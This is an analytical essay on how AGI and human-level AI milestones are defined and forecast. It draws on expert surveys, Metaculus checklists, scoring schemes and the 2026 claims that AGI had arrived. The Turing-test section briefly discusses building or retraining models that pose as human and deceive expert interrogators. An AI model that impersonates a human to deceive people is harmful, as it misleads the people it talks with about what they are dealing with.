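Both groups expected machines to replace surgeons decades before they replaced AI researchers. In 2023, when respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners.

The table also shows that much of the gap appears even when the question is about a single job. People who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years but to do the work of an AI researcher in 109. Their date for AI researchers was five years later than their date for all occupations, which include AI researchers, though so small a difference may be noise in forecasts that far out.

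This is a problem for Zvi's suggested explanation in *AI Impacts Survey*, that respondents expect society to bar machines from at least one job. One protected job would be enough to delay FAOL, but it wouldn't make AI researchers so hard to replace. Laws and patients' preferences are also more likely to protect surgeons than AI researchers, yet respondents expected machines to replace surgeons much sooner.

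Some respondents probably did confuse what machines could do with what employers would let them do. The 2023 question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but even Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", which the question rules out. Respondents hurrying through the survey could easily have made the same mistake.

The most plausible explanation is that thinking about particular jobs changed people's answers. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated, then named one they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job they can think of will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures ordinary ones. Respondents may also think of a job as more than its tasks. In 2023, they expected that in 19 years AI would be able to research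 and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. Such papers are most of an AI researcher's visible output, but the job also involves deciding over many years what is worth studying.

If this is right, the FAOL date might be better because respondents had thought harder, or worse because they had focused on one difficult case. The second looks likelier if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably surpass the best research teams in 2027, because the 2016 dates for AI researchers would then be too late by most of a century. However, researchers' forecasts aren't always too late. *Forecasting AI Progress* calculates that the 2016 forecasts implied about four of the survey's milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, but only two were.

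Neither 2042 nor 2098 should be called the experts' date for human-level AI. Anyone who quotes 2042 should add that other researchers in the same survey, asked about a nearly identical event, said 2098.

### Effects of the question's form and of who answers

Survey results differ partly because the definitions set different thresholds, and partly for reasons unrelated to the milestone. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey with 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences. It asked when AI could match or beat a typical human at a given share of the tasks people are paid to do. The table compares the effect of changing that share with the effects of other changes, each measured within one survey.

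| What changes | Earlier 50% year | Later 50% year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 99% of paid tasks (2018) | 2043 | 2068 | 25 years |
| Respondents supply years or probabilities (2023) | 2040 | 2057 | 17 years |
| Respondents studied in Asia or North America (2016) | 2046 | 2090 | 44 years |
| Analysts' method of combining answers (2016) | 2058 | 2061 | 3 years |

The same people answered both the 90% and 99% questions, so the 25-year difference comes from the definition. They expected the last nine percentage points to take as long as the first ninety. Fifteen thought AI might never do 99% of tasks, compared with six for 90%. Requiring one broadly capable system instead of a collection of narrow ones added seven and a half years to the median at 90% but nothing at 99%. Perhaps respondents thought automating the last few tasks would require a general system.

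People may be much less sensitive to a threshold when they see only one. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, new respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 respondents had been asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply, and the same analysis put their 50% date at 2058. The easier milestone should have had the earlier date. The 2019 researchers also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey about the stricter milestone again. Their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could be chance.

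Forecasts for the same milestone also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents name the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Others estimate its probability at set dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. People who name years give much earlier dates, although a consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way. In 2023, they put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who estimated probabilities.

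Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the surveys give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore lies between the forecasts of two groups, which differed by more than the 13 years the combined forecast had moved since 2022. That movement is still informative because both surveys used the same mixture of forms.

The 2019 survey found the same effect, with waits about 43% shorter among people who supplied years. *Forecasting AI Progress* overstates the reduction as 57%. The regression coefficient of −0.57 applies to the logarithm of the wait, and e to the power −0.57 is about 0.57, so the waits were 57% as long. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so part of the 21-year difference between their 50% year and the one from 2016 probably comes from the form of the question rather than the stricter definition.

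The largest difference in the table is between groups of respondents. In 2016, people who had studied in North America expected to wait 74 years for HLMI, while those who had studied in Asia expected to wait 30. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than everyone else. They replied at 84% of the average rate, according to AI Impacts, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

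The choice of conference has a similar effect. One of the three events in the 2018 survey was a joint meeting on human-level AI, which included the annual AGI conference whose participants had answered the 2009 survey. The regression by Gruetzemacher and colleagues implies that people at that meeting expected to wait about half as long as people at the other two events for AI to do 90% or 99% of tasks.

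*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* describes a 2017 survey whose median 50% years were 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for roboticists and 2039 for 548 online readers of an article about a poker program. Surveying interested readers instead of specialists can therefore produce a date more than twenty years earlier.

The surveys of authors may now have the opposite problem. Portfolio reports that they probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample. These researchers can see unreleased models, which should improve their forecasts, but their careers and often the value of their shares depend on rapid progress. Adding more of them would probably move the date earlier, but it would be unclear whether the forecast had improved.

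By comparison, the analysts' method of combining answers hardly affects the 50% year. It affects the 10% and 90% years more, because the method used in 2019 produces a steeper curve, which brings those years closer together.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. Its definition of AGI settles many details that other surveys leave open:

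- A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.
- The comparison is with how well people did the work in 2025.
- Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The milestone counts as reached if most of the panel agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, so forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. Even a careful definition is easy to misreport. A footnote in the institute's own post describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

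The median expert gave the event an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave it a 50% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it a 50% chance by 2047. These dates look too early beside the other surveys because they leave out futures in which the panel never agrees. The experts' unconditional chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance must be 62.5%, halfway between the experts' 50% by 2050 and their 75% by 2065. If the median answers are treated as one person's forecast, the comparable 50% year is about 2057.

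This is 15 years later than the date for HLMI from December 2024, although HLMI is harder in most respects. It includes physical work, exempts no tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A machine that met the HLMI definition would meet nearly all the panel's technical conditions. Turning it into a product and persuading a majority of the panel might take a few years, but probably not 15. Much of the difference must come from who answered and how the institute asked.

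The panel may also be too cautious. Its experts expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast therefore allowed for only 18 more minutes of improvement in over seven months. This shows that they underestimated progress on a benchmark, but, as Naam argues, that isn't the same as progress at work.

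A loose definition produces much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The definition set no cost limit and didn't require the system to master every occupation. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031.

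The researchers and the institute's panel are different people, so the definition can't explain all of the gap of more than two decades. But a researcher could give both answers without contradicting themselves, because a model that writes software, proves theorems and summarises contracts does a wide range of intellectual tasks, even if it can't outperform a good professional in every office job.

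### What a list of jobs leaves out

Whether a machine has reached a job-based milestone can depend on how much it costs to run. Suppose a machine needs $300 of computing to do a task for which a person charges $100. It could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition, which doesn't mention cost, and the panel's, which allows up to $500, but it would fail the definition of HLMI used since 2016. The result also depends on whose wages count, since the same machine might be cheaper than a worker in Zurich and more expensive than one in Dhaka. If automation then pushed wages down, a machine could stop being cheaper than people even though its performance hadn't declined.

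Regulation can keep people employed after machines can do their work, so a forecast of full automation of labour (FAOL) is not a forecast of when people will lose their jobs. A country might require a human doctor to approve every prescription long after machines prescribe better and more cheaply. Hospitals could then employ as many doctors as before, even after both HLMI and FAOL had arrived.

Ignoring adoption also makes it harder to tell when a milestone has been reached. The AI Impacts surveys count an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to build a system for it within a year, but nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done. The 2019 survey asked instead when somebody would achieve each task and make the result public. This is much easier to check, but the date then depends on whether anyone wants to do it. For example, it might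 be possible to build a machine that replaces auctioneers twenty years before any company decides to.

Surveys also differ in whether they include physical work. The institute's panel leaves out jobs such as nursing and bricklaying, so AGI in its sense could arrive while people still did a large share of the world's work. Excluding physical work might not have changed the dates much in 2023, when respondents expected it to take 17 years for AI to be able to wire a new house and 22 for it to be able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. After the mathematical results of 2026, a forecaster might well reverse that order, and including physical work would then change the dates much more.

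Jobs also change as machines take over parts of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a lawyer whose typical tasks AI can do half of, but whom it can't replace entirely. She will use the time she saves for other work. Suppose her job consisted of 20 tasks in 2025 and machines learn to do 18 of them. By 2030 she has handed those over, kept the other two and taken on six new ones, such as checking contracts the machines draft and explaining them to clients. If machines can do one of the new tasks, they can do 90% of the tasks in her 2025 job but only one-eighth of those in her 2030 job.

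The panel's definition fixes the standard of performance at 2025, and the 2018 survey counted only tasks that people were paid to do at the time. A fixed list gives forecasters a stable target, but after twenty years it may describe work that hardly anyone does. If the list is updated as the labour market changes, it will tend to fill with tasks that machines do badly, because people will tend to move into those tasks. Machines could then transform most of the economy and still seem no closer to doing everything that people are paid for.

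## Checklists that combine several tests

Deep Blue, Aristo and AlphaFold each did well on one kind of test, but none of them could have done what the others did. A checklist excludes such narrow systems by requiring a single system to pass several tests that have little in common. Each test can be narrow enough to judge easily, because together the tests cover a broad range of abilities.

### Two questions on Metaculus

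Metaculus has two questions of this kind, both from 2020. The easier one is about "weakly general AI". Its original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, set four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret.
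- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the exam pages.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

An example of a Winograd schema is "the lorry got stuck under the bridge because it was too low". Here "it" means the bridge, but changing "low" to "tall" makes "it" mean the lorry.

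The harder question is about "general AI", and only some humans need to be able to meet its criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, gives the wording:

- Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware.
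- Average 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
- Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or name the parts of the car while building it. A bundle of separate programs, one for each test, therefore wouldn't qualify.

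Both questions were still open on 26 October 2026. The table gives a judgement of where AI systems stood on each criterion.

| Question | Criterion | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Silver-medal Turing test | Not shown; models have passed easier tests |
| Weak | Winograd schemas | Very probably met |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | Very probably met, apart from an early limit on training data |
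| Weak | Montezuma's Revenge | Uncertain |
| General | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Not shown |
| General | Model car | Not shown |
| General | MMLU | Very probably met on average |
| General | APPS | Probably within reach |

The SAT criterion originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Outsiders can't check this for a model trained on much of the internet, and Metaculus had dropped the condition by March 2026. The mathematics is no longer an obstacle for models that solve research problems. It is less clear whether a model could pass the Montezuma's Revenge criterion. GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 quickly, but those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, an online discussion from the time of GPT-4, one commenter thought it would be amusing if a text-based system met every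 other criterion and failed on this technicality.

The general question has also become easier. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, by March 2026 the MMLU criterion required only the 90% average. A model that scores 92% in 56 subjects and 60% in the last averages 91.4%, so it passes under the new wording but would have failed under the old one. According to an undated summary on Longterm Wiki, systems from the time of OpenAI's o3 were furthest behind on robotics and coding. Coding has improved a great deal since then, so the car and the Turing test are now the most likely obstacles.

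### The latest of four dates

A system completes a checklist only when it passes the last item, so the checklist's date is the latest of its items' dates. For any year t,

P(all items by t) ≤ the smallest P(single item by t).

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances of AI passing each item in the weak question by some year: 95% for the Winograd schemas, 95% for the SAT, 90% for Montezuma's Revenge and 40% for the Turing test. Her chance for the whole checklist can't exceed 40%. If the items are independent, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or about 32%. It can't be below 20%, because the chances of failing the items (5%, 5%, 10% and 60%) add up to 80%. In practice the items probably aren't independent, since a better model tends to do better on all of them, which brings the figure closer to 40%.

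Progress on the easy items has little effect on the forecast at this stage. Becoming certain of the first three would raise the forecaster's independent estimate only from 32% to 40%, while doubling her chance for the Turing test to 80% would double the estimate to 65%.

The forecast date for passing every test on a checklist can be late even if no single test looks hard. If four independent tests each have a 50% chance of being passed by 2030, the chance that all four are passed by then is only about 6%. The chance of passing all four reaches 50% only when the chance for each test reaches about 84%.

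### Why the date moved later while models improved

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the medians for both questions up to 2023. The later figures come from copies of Metaculus pages.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet asked |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
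| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between 2020 and 2023, the weak question's median forecast date moved about 24 years earlier as language models improved on several items at once. By July 2026 it had moved later again by more than two and a half years, although models were still improving quickly.

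This is partly because a system must pass every test on the checklist. Once forecasters were nearly certain that models could handle the Winograd schemas and the SAT, better models could bring the date forward only by making success on the remaining tests more likely. In 2023 a LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, argued that the Turing test was the hardest item because it was the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep questioning the machine about it. Forecasters then gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024. The post said it was hard to imagine how one could, and no system had met them by that date.

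If the only thing missing were for somebody to stage a suitable test with a suitable system, and the chance of this were 29% each year however good the models were, the median date would always be two years away. The actual median was two years away in November 2025 and still two years away in June 2026.

Forecasts also move later simply because time passes. In August 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If no system had qualified by 9 January, a consistent forecaster would rule out the dates up to then, which held 25% of the probability. The new median would be the old 62.5% point, between April 2027 and June 2030. The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028, which is within that range. The later date is therefore no evidence that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI, since they may only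 have been ruling out dates that had passed.

The trend reversed after July, and by late October the median had moved nearly a year earlier for the weak question and about two years earlier for the general one. The lower quartile for the weak question was 23 September 2026, more than a month before the forecast date, so forecasters were putting a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. Some may not have updated their answers, but the rules also make such a forecast reasonable. If judges later decide that a system met the criteria, the question resolves to the day its capabilities became public, so a qualifying system might already have been announced.

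The general question has moved less since 2023. Its median was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 by that November, and 2030 again a year later. The most similar question about a single item is Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022), for which forecasters gave May 2029 in October 2025. The checklist's date was about four years later, which is consistent with the arithmetic and suggests that forecasters expected the robotics to take longer. But only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, compared with about 1,800 for the checklist, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the two groups.

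### Tests that nobody runs

The Loebner Prize would have been the obvious place to settle the silver-medal criterion. In its traditional finals, each of four judges spent 25 minutes questioning a program and a human side by side. With so few judges, whether a program fools half of them depends partly on luck. If a perfect imitation has an even chance with each judge, it will fool at least two of the four only 69% of the time. A program with a 20% chance against each judge would still do so 18% of the time. The Metaculus criterion includes the word "reliably", so one lucky final shouldn't be enough to meet it.

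In the last Loebner Prize contest, in 2019, members of the public chatted with programs they knew weren't human. Five people forecast the date of the first silver medal in Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), and their median was 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" about a month after opening it. The weakly general AI question can resolve without the Loebner Prize because it accepts any test of the same type, but somebody still has to organise one.

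In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When*, where people bet on a high-quality adversarial Turing test, one user asked when the tests would take place and another replied that probably none were planned. A trader sold his shares because he thought a pass would require somebody to make the test and somebody to build a "deeply misaligned" frontier model. He argued that developers constrain their best models not to appear human, so a pass could come years after models had the ability.

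The trader is right that these constraints can cause a delay, but he probably exaggerates it. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 imitated people well in Jones and Bergen's experiments with only a prompt. Organisers could also retrain a model with public weights, such as the LLaMA that Jones and Bergen tested, to pose as human. The delay would then last about as long as public models take to catch up with the best private ones. A developer could still make its leading models refuse to impersonate people even when prompted, and this would matter more in a two-hour interrogation than in five minutes of small talk.

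Forecasts seem to depend on whether a test has an organiser. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030. For the long, informed, adversarial test, their upper quartile for the date of a pass was October 2033, which implies less than a 75% chance before 2030. The tests are similar, but another Manifold commenter says that Long Bets, which hosts the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, appears committed to staging its test by 2029. Differences in the rules or the forecasters could also explain the gap.

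Other tests on the checklist have the same problem. A robotics company that could build the model Ferrari might prefer to demonstrate something customers will pay for. APPS dates from 2021, and developers have largely moved on to harder programming tests, so a model could be able to score above 90% for years before anybody published the result.

Both Metaculus questions can resolve without anyone running the tests, either on a "confident credible statement" by developers that their system meets the criteria or on a ruling by the question's author and two AI experts. But a company that has trained its model to admit it is an AI has little reason to announce that the model could deceive an expert for two hours. The experts making a ruling would have to guess how a test would have turned out, and they might disagree about that as much as people disagree about AGI.

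### Levels instead of a pass mark

A pass-or-fail checklist discards most of what its tests measure. A system that passes every test except building the car gets the same result as one that passes none. A system might also pass every test on the general question's list and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks, because no test requires it to work independently for that long.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. It rates a system by its performance and classifies it as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) give the thresholds.

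| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2* (2024) classifies Deep Blue as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and the general language models of about 2024 as only "Emerging AGI". Even the second level, "Competent", is demanding because AI is compared with skilled adults. Since most people can't translate, a competent AI translator has to match the median person who can.

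*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as the second level, "Competent AGI", which requires median human performance on most cognitive tasks. People can again disagree about what "most" means. Suppose a system does ten tasks at the 99th, 99th, 97th, 95th, 92nd, 90th, 70th, 55th, 40th and 10th percentiles. The system is Expert if "most" means six tasks, Competent if it means eight, and Emerging if it means nine.

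In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scale for treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five degrees based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. This is an improvement for systems that fall between chess programs and human-like generalists. It also gives forecasters more thresholds whose dates they can predict, but someone still has to list the tasks and test the system on them.

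### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, measures AI systems against a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests designed for humans and give each ability 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. They scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

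| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explaining how the Cold War ended | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding a detail in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Following a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
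| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. A forecaster can also use the individual scores to see which abilities improved between the two models. Anyone can assess the abilities with the best methods available, rather than a fixed dataset, so developers can't simply train on the answers, but two assessors might score the same model differently.

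It isn't clear how much help the model is allowed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition doesn't specify whether prompted performance is enough. Memory raises the same problem. If software saves notes from each conversation and shows them to the model the next day, the model may recall yesterday's shopping list without having learned anything itself. An assessor who counts the notes as memory could give the same model a substantially higher score.

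Although the score rises gradually, the milestone is still a checklist, because a system reaches 100% only when it has passed every part. Its date is again the date when a system passes the last part. Some parts, such as keeping a beat, have little to do with what people usually want from AGI. The standard is also stricter than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A deaf professor would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, though she clearly has general intelligence.

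A lower pass mark would create the opposite problem, as Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues. A system that scored 100% on nine abilities and 0% on memory storage would average 90%, yet it would be like a colleague who forgot every evening what she had learned that day. Fourati therefore replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean,

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

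where the s values are the scores for the n abilities. With p equal to 1 this is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives weak abilities more influence, and in the limit only the weakest counts, as in a Metaculus checklist. Fourati averages the results over values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score falls from 58% (his figure for the ordinary average) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

Fourati's objection to averaging is sound, but his exact figures depend on how he handles zeros. The geometric mean (p = 0) is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing its memory score with 1% instead would give about 39%, although a memory that scores 1% is hardly more useful than none. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, but this is weak support because percentages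 on two unrelated scales can easily be similar by chance.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Another way to make a checklist less strict is to let a system miss a few items. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on ten tasks. They agree in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

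Four are tasks they would expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require an expert, who must write sound legal briefs and bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines. The other four are at the limit of human ability:

- writing Pulitzer-quality books
- writing Oscar-quality screenplays
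- making Nobel-quality discoveries
- turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that software can check

Even a system that did the first six items would need two of these. The proofs look most promising after the mathematical results of 2026, but the agreed test requires the system to succeed with all 20 papers, which come from different fields. A system with an independent 95% chance of success on each paper would pass only 36% of the time.

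Suppose AI is certain to manage the first six tasks and the proofs by the end of 2027, and has an independent 30% chance at each of the other three. It then needs only one of those three, so its chance of reaching the milestone is 66%. If all ten tasks were required, the chance would be under 3%. Allowing missed items therefore makes the milestone much easier to reach, but a single item can still change the result substantially. If the judges found that long programs still contained bugs, AI would need two of the three uncertain tasks, and its chance would drop to 22%.

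Brundage gave Marcus odds of ten to one, staking $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000. Those odds favour Brundage only if he has at least a 91% chance of winning, and early Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17% chance. The two men left out physical tasks, partly to keep the result from depending on advances in hardware. They also allowed some tailoring of a system to each task, so their requirement for a single system is looser than Metaculus's.

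In Marcus and Brundage's bet, a task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, which they put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no system has attempted it. This stops a lack of commercial interest from deciding the bet. It also means that the judges may have to estimate whether AI could have written an Oscar-quality screenplay within those limits, when no system has tried.

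## Whether the milestones have already been passed

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four academics at UC San Diego who think human-level AI already exists. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests at the same university). Unlike the checklists, their comment doesn't set a pass mark. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

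### The case that human-level AI has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. Erika Johnson, who describes the comment for the university, lists four things that they think general intelligence doesn't require:

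- Perfection. Experts make mistakes even in their own specialism.
- Universality. No person can do every cognitive task. If general intelligence required expertise in every field, Einstein and Marie Curie would both fail, as the Czech news site EuroZprávy reports.
- Human likeness. The brain may be only one way of producing intelligence.
- Superhuman ability. No individual greatly surpasses humans in nearly every domain, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine.

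A system could therefore qualify even if it sometimes invents facts, can't do some jobs and works nothing like a brain. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The examples in the table come from Johnson and from a longer summary by ZDNet Korea.

| Level | Examples | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Passing school exams, holding an adequate conversation, simple reasoning | Met |
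| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, complex code, dozens of languages | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary discoveries, consistently beating the top experts in several fields | Not required |

They argue that people already judge one another this way. People decide whether a colleague understands something by what she says and which problems she can solve, without looking inside her head, and their confidence grows with the evidence. Chen and colleagues think machines should be judged the same way, and that language models have already provided more evidence than people normally ask of each other. The mathematical results later in 2026 strengthened their case by adding some evidence at the third level, although an expert guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis.

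They also answer ten common objections. To the objection that language models have no body, they reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. To the objection that models don't set their own goals, they reply that an oracle could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. To the objection that models need far more data than children do, they reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master is no less skilled than someone who reached the same strength in one year.

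Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous were unconvinced. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues call it bias when critics mention human tasks that require a body. They could answer that "almost all" allows a few exceptions, but then someone would have to count them. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because, in ZDNet Korea's account, they credit children, ordinary adults and Einstein alike with general intelligence. If a child has it, a machine could have it too and still be unable to do most jobs. The comment could therefore be right about general intelligence without settling whether AI has reached any of the job-based milestones.

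Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected to judging by behaviour alone. In principle, an enormous table of stored answers could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He argued that how something produces its answers is relevant evidence, so it isn't biased to draw different conclusions from the same answers. This objection supports treating the same exam mark as weaker evidence of broad ability in a machine than in a person, though it doesn't affect whether the machine has passed the test.

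### The declarations of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative about GPT-6 Astra than the headlines suggested. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, he said at a press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this model. He also said that "for me personally", AGI was already here. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and pointed out that it no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials didn't formally claim AGI either.

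Brockman came closest to naming a milestone in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A poll could test this prediction. In the Cybernews poll in October, about 23 of 103 researchers thought AGI already existed, far from a majority. The wider public might answer differently, and the next model might change some minds.

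Jensen Huang's declaration is harder to assess because he named no test. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that it was his second of the year, and that he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had dismissed the term "AGI" as effectively meaningless shortly before the second. His post also promoted Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them and had 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang may still be right, but his judgement is the only evidence he offered, and his commercial interest is a good reason to give it less weight.

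Sam Altman, Brockman's colleague, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that Brockman was using "AGI" as a marketing term. Declaring AGI no longer shifts money between OpenAI and Microsoft, so Brockman, OpenAI's president, can declare it without anyone having to verify the claim.

### The case against

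A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which is linked to the conference series where the 2009 survey took place, gave the most systematic reply. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it assessed Astra against a long list of tests that researchers had proposed. One is the coffee test, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. For some of the others, including Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

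The society also points out that a more capable internal model, not Astra, produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Without this correction, a list of what AI did in 2026 can make it look as if one system did it all.

OpenAI's own figures don't show that Astra meets the definition in the company's Charter, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results don't show whether Astra is better or worse than people at such work.

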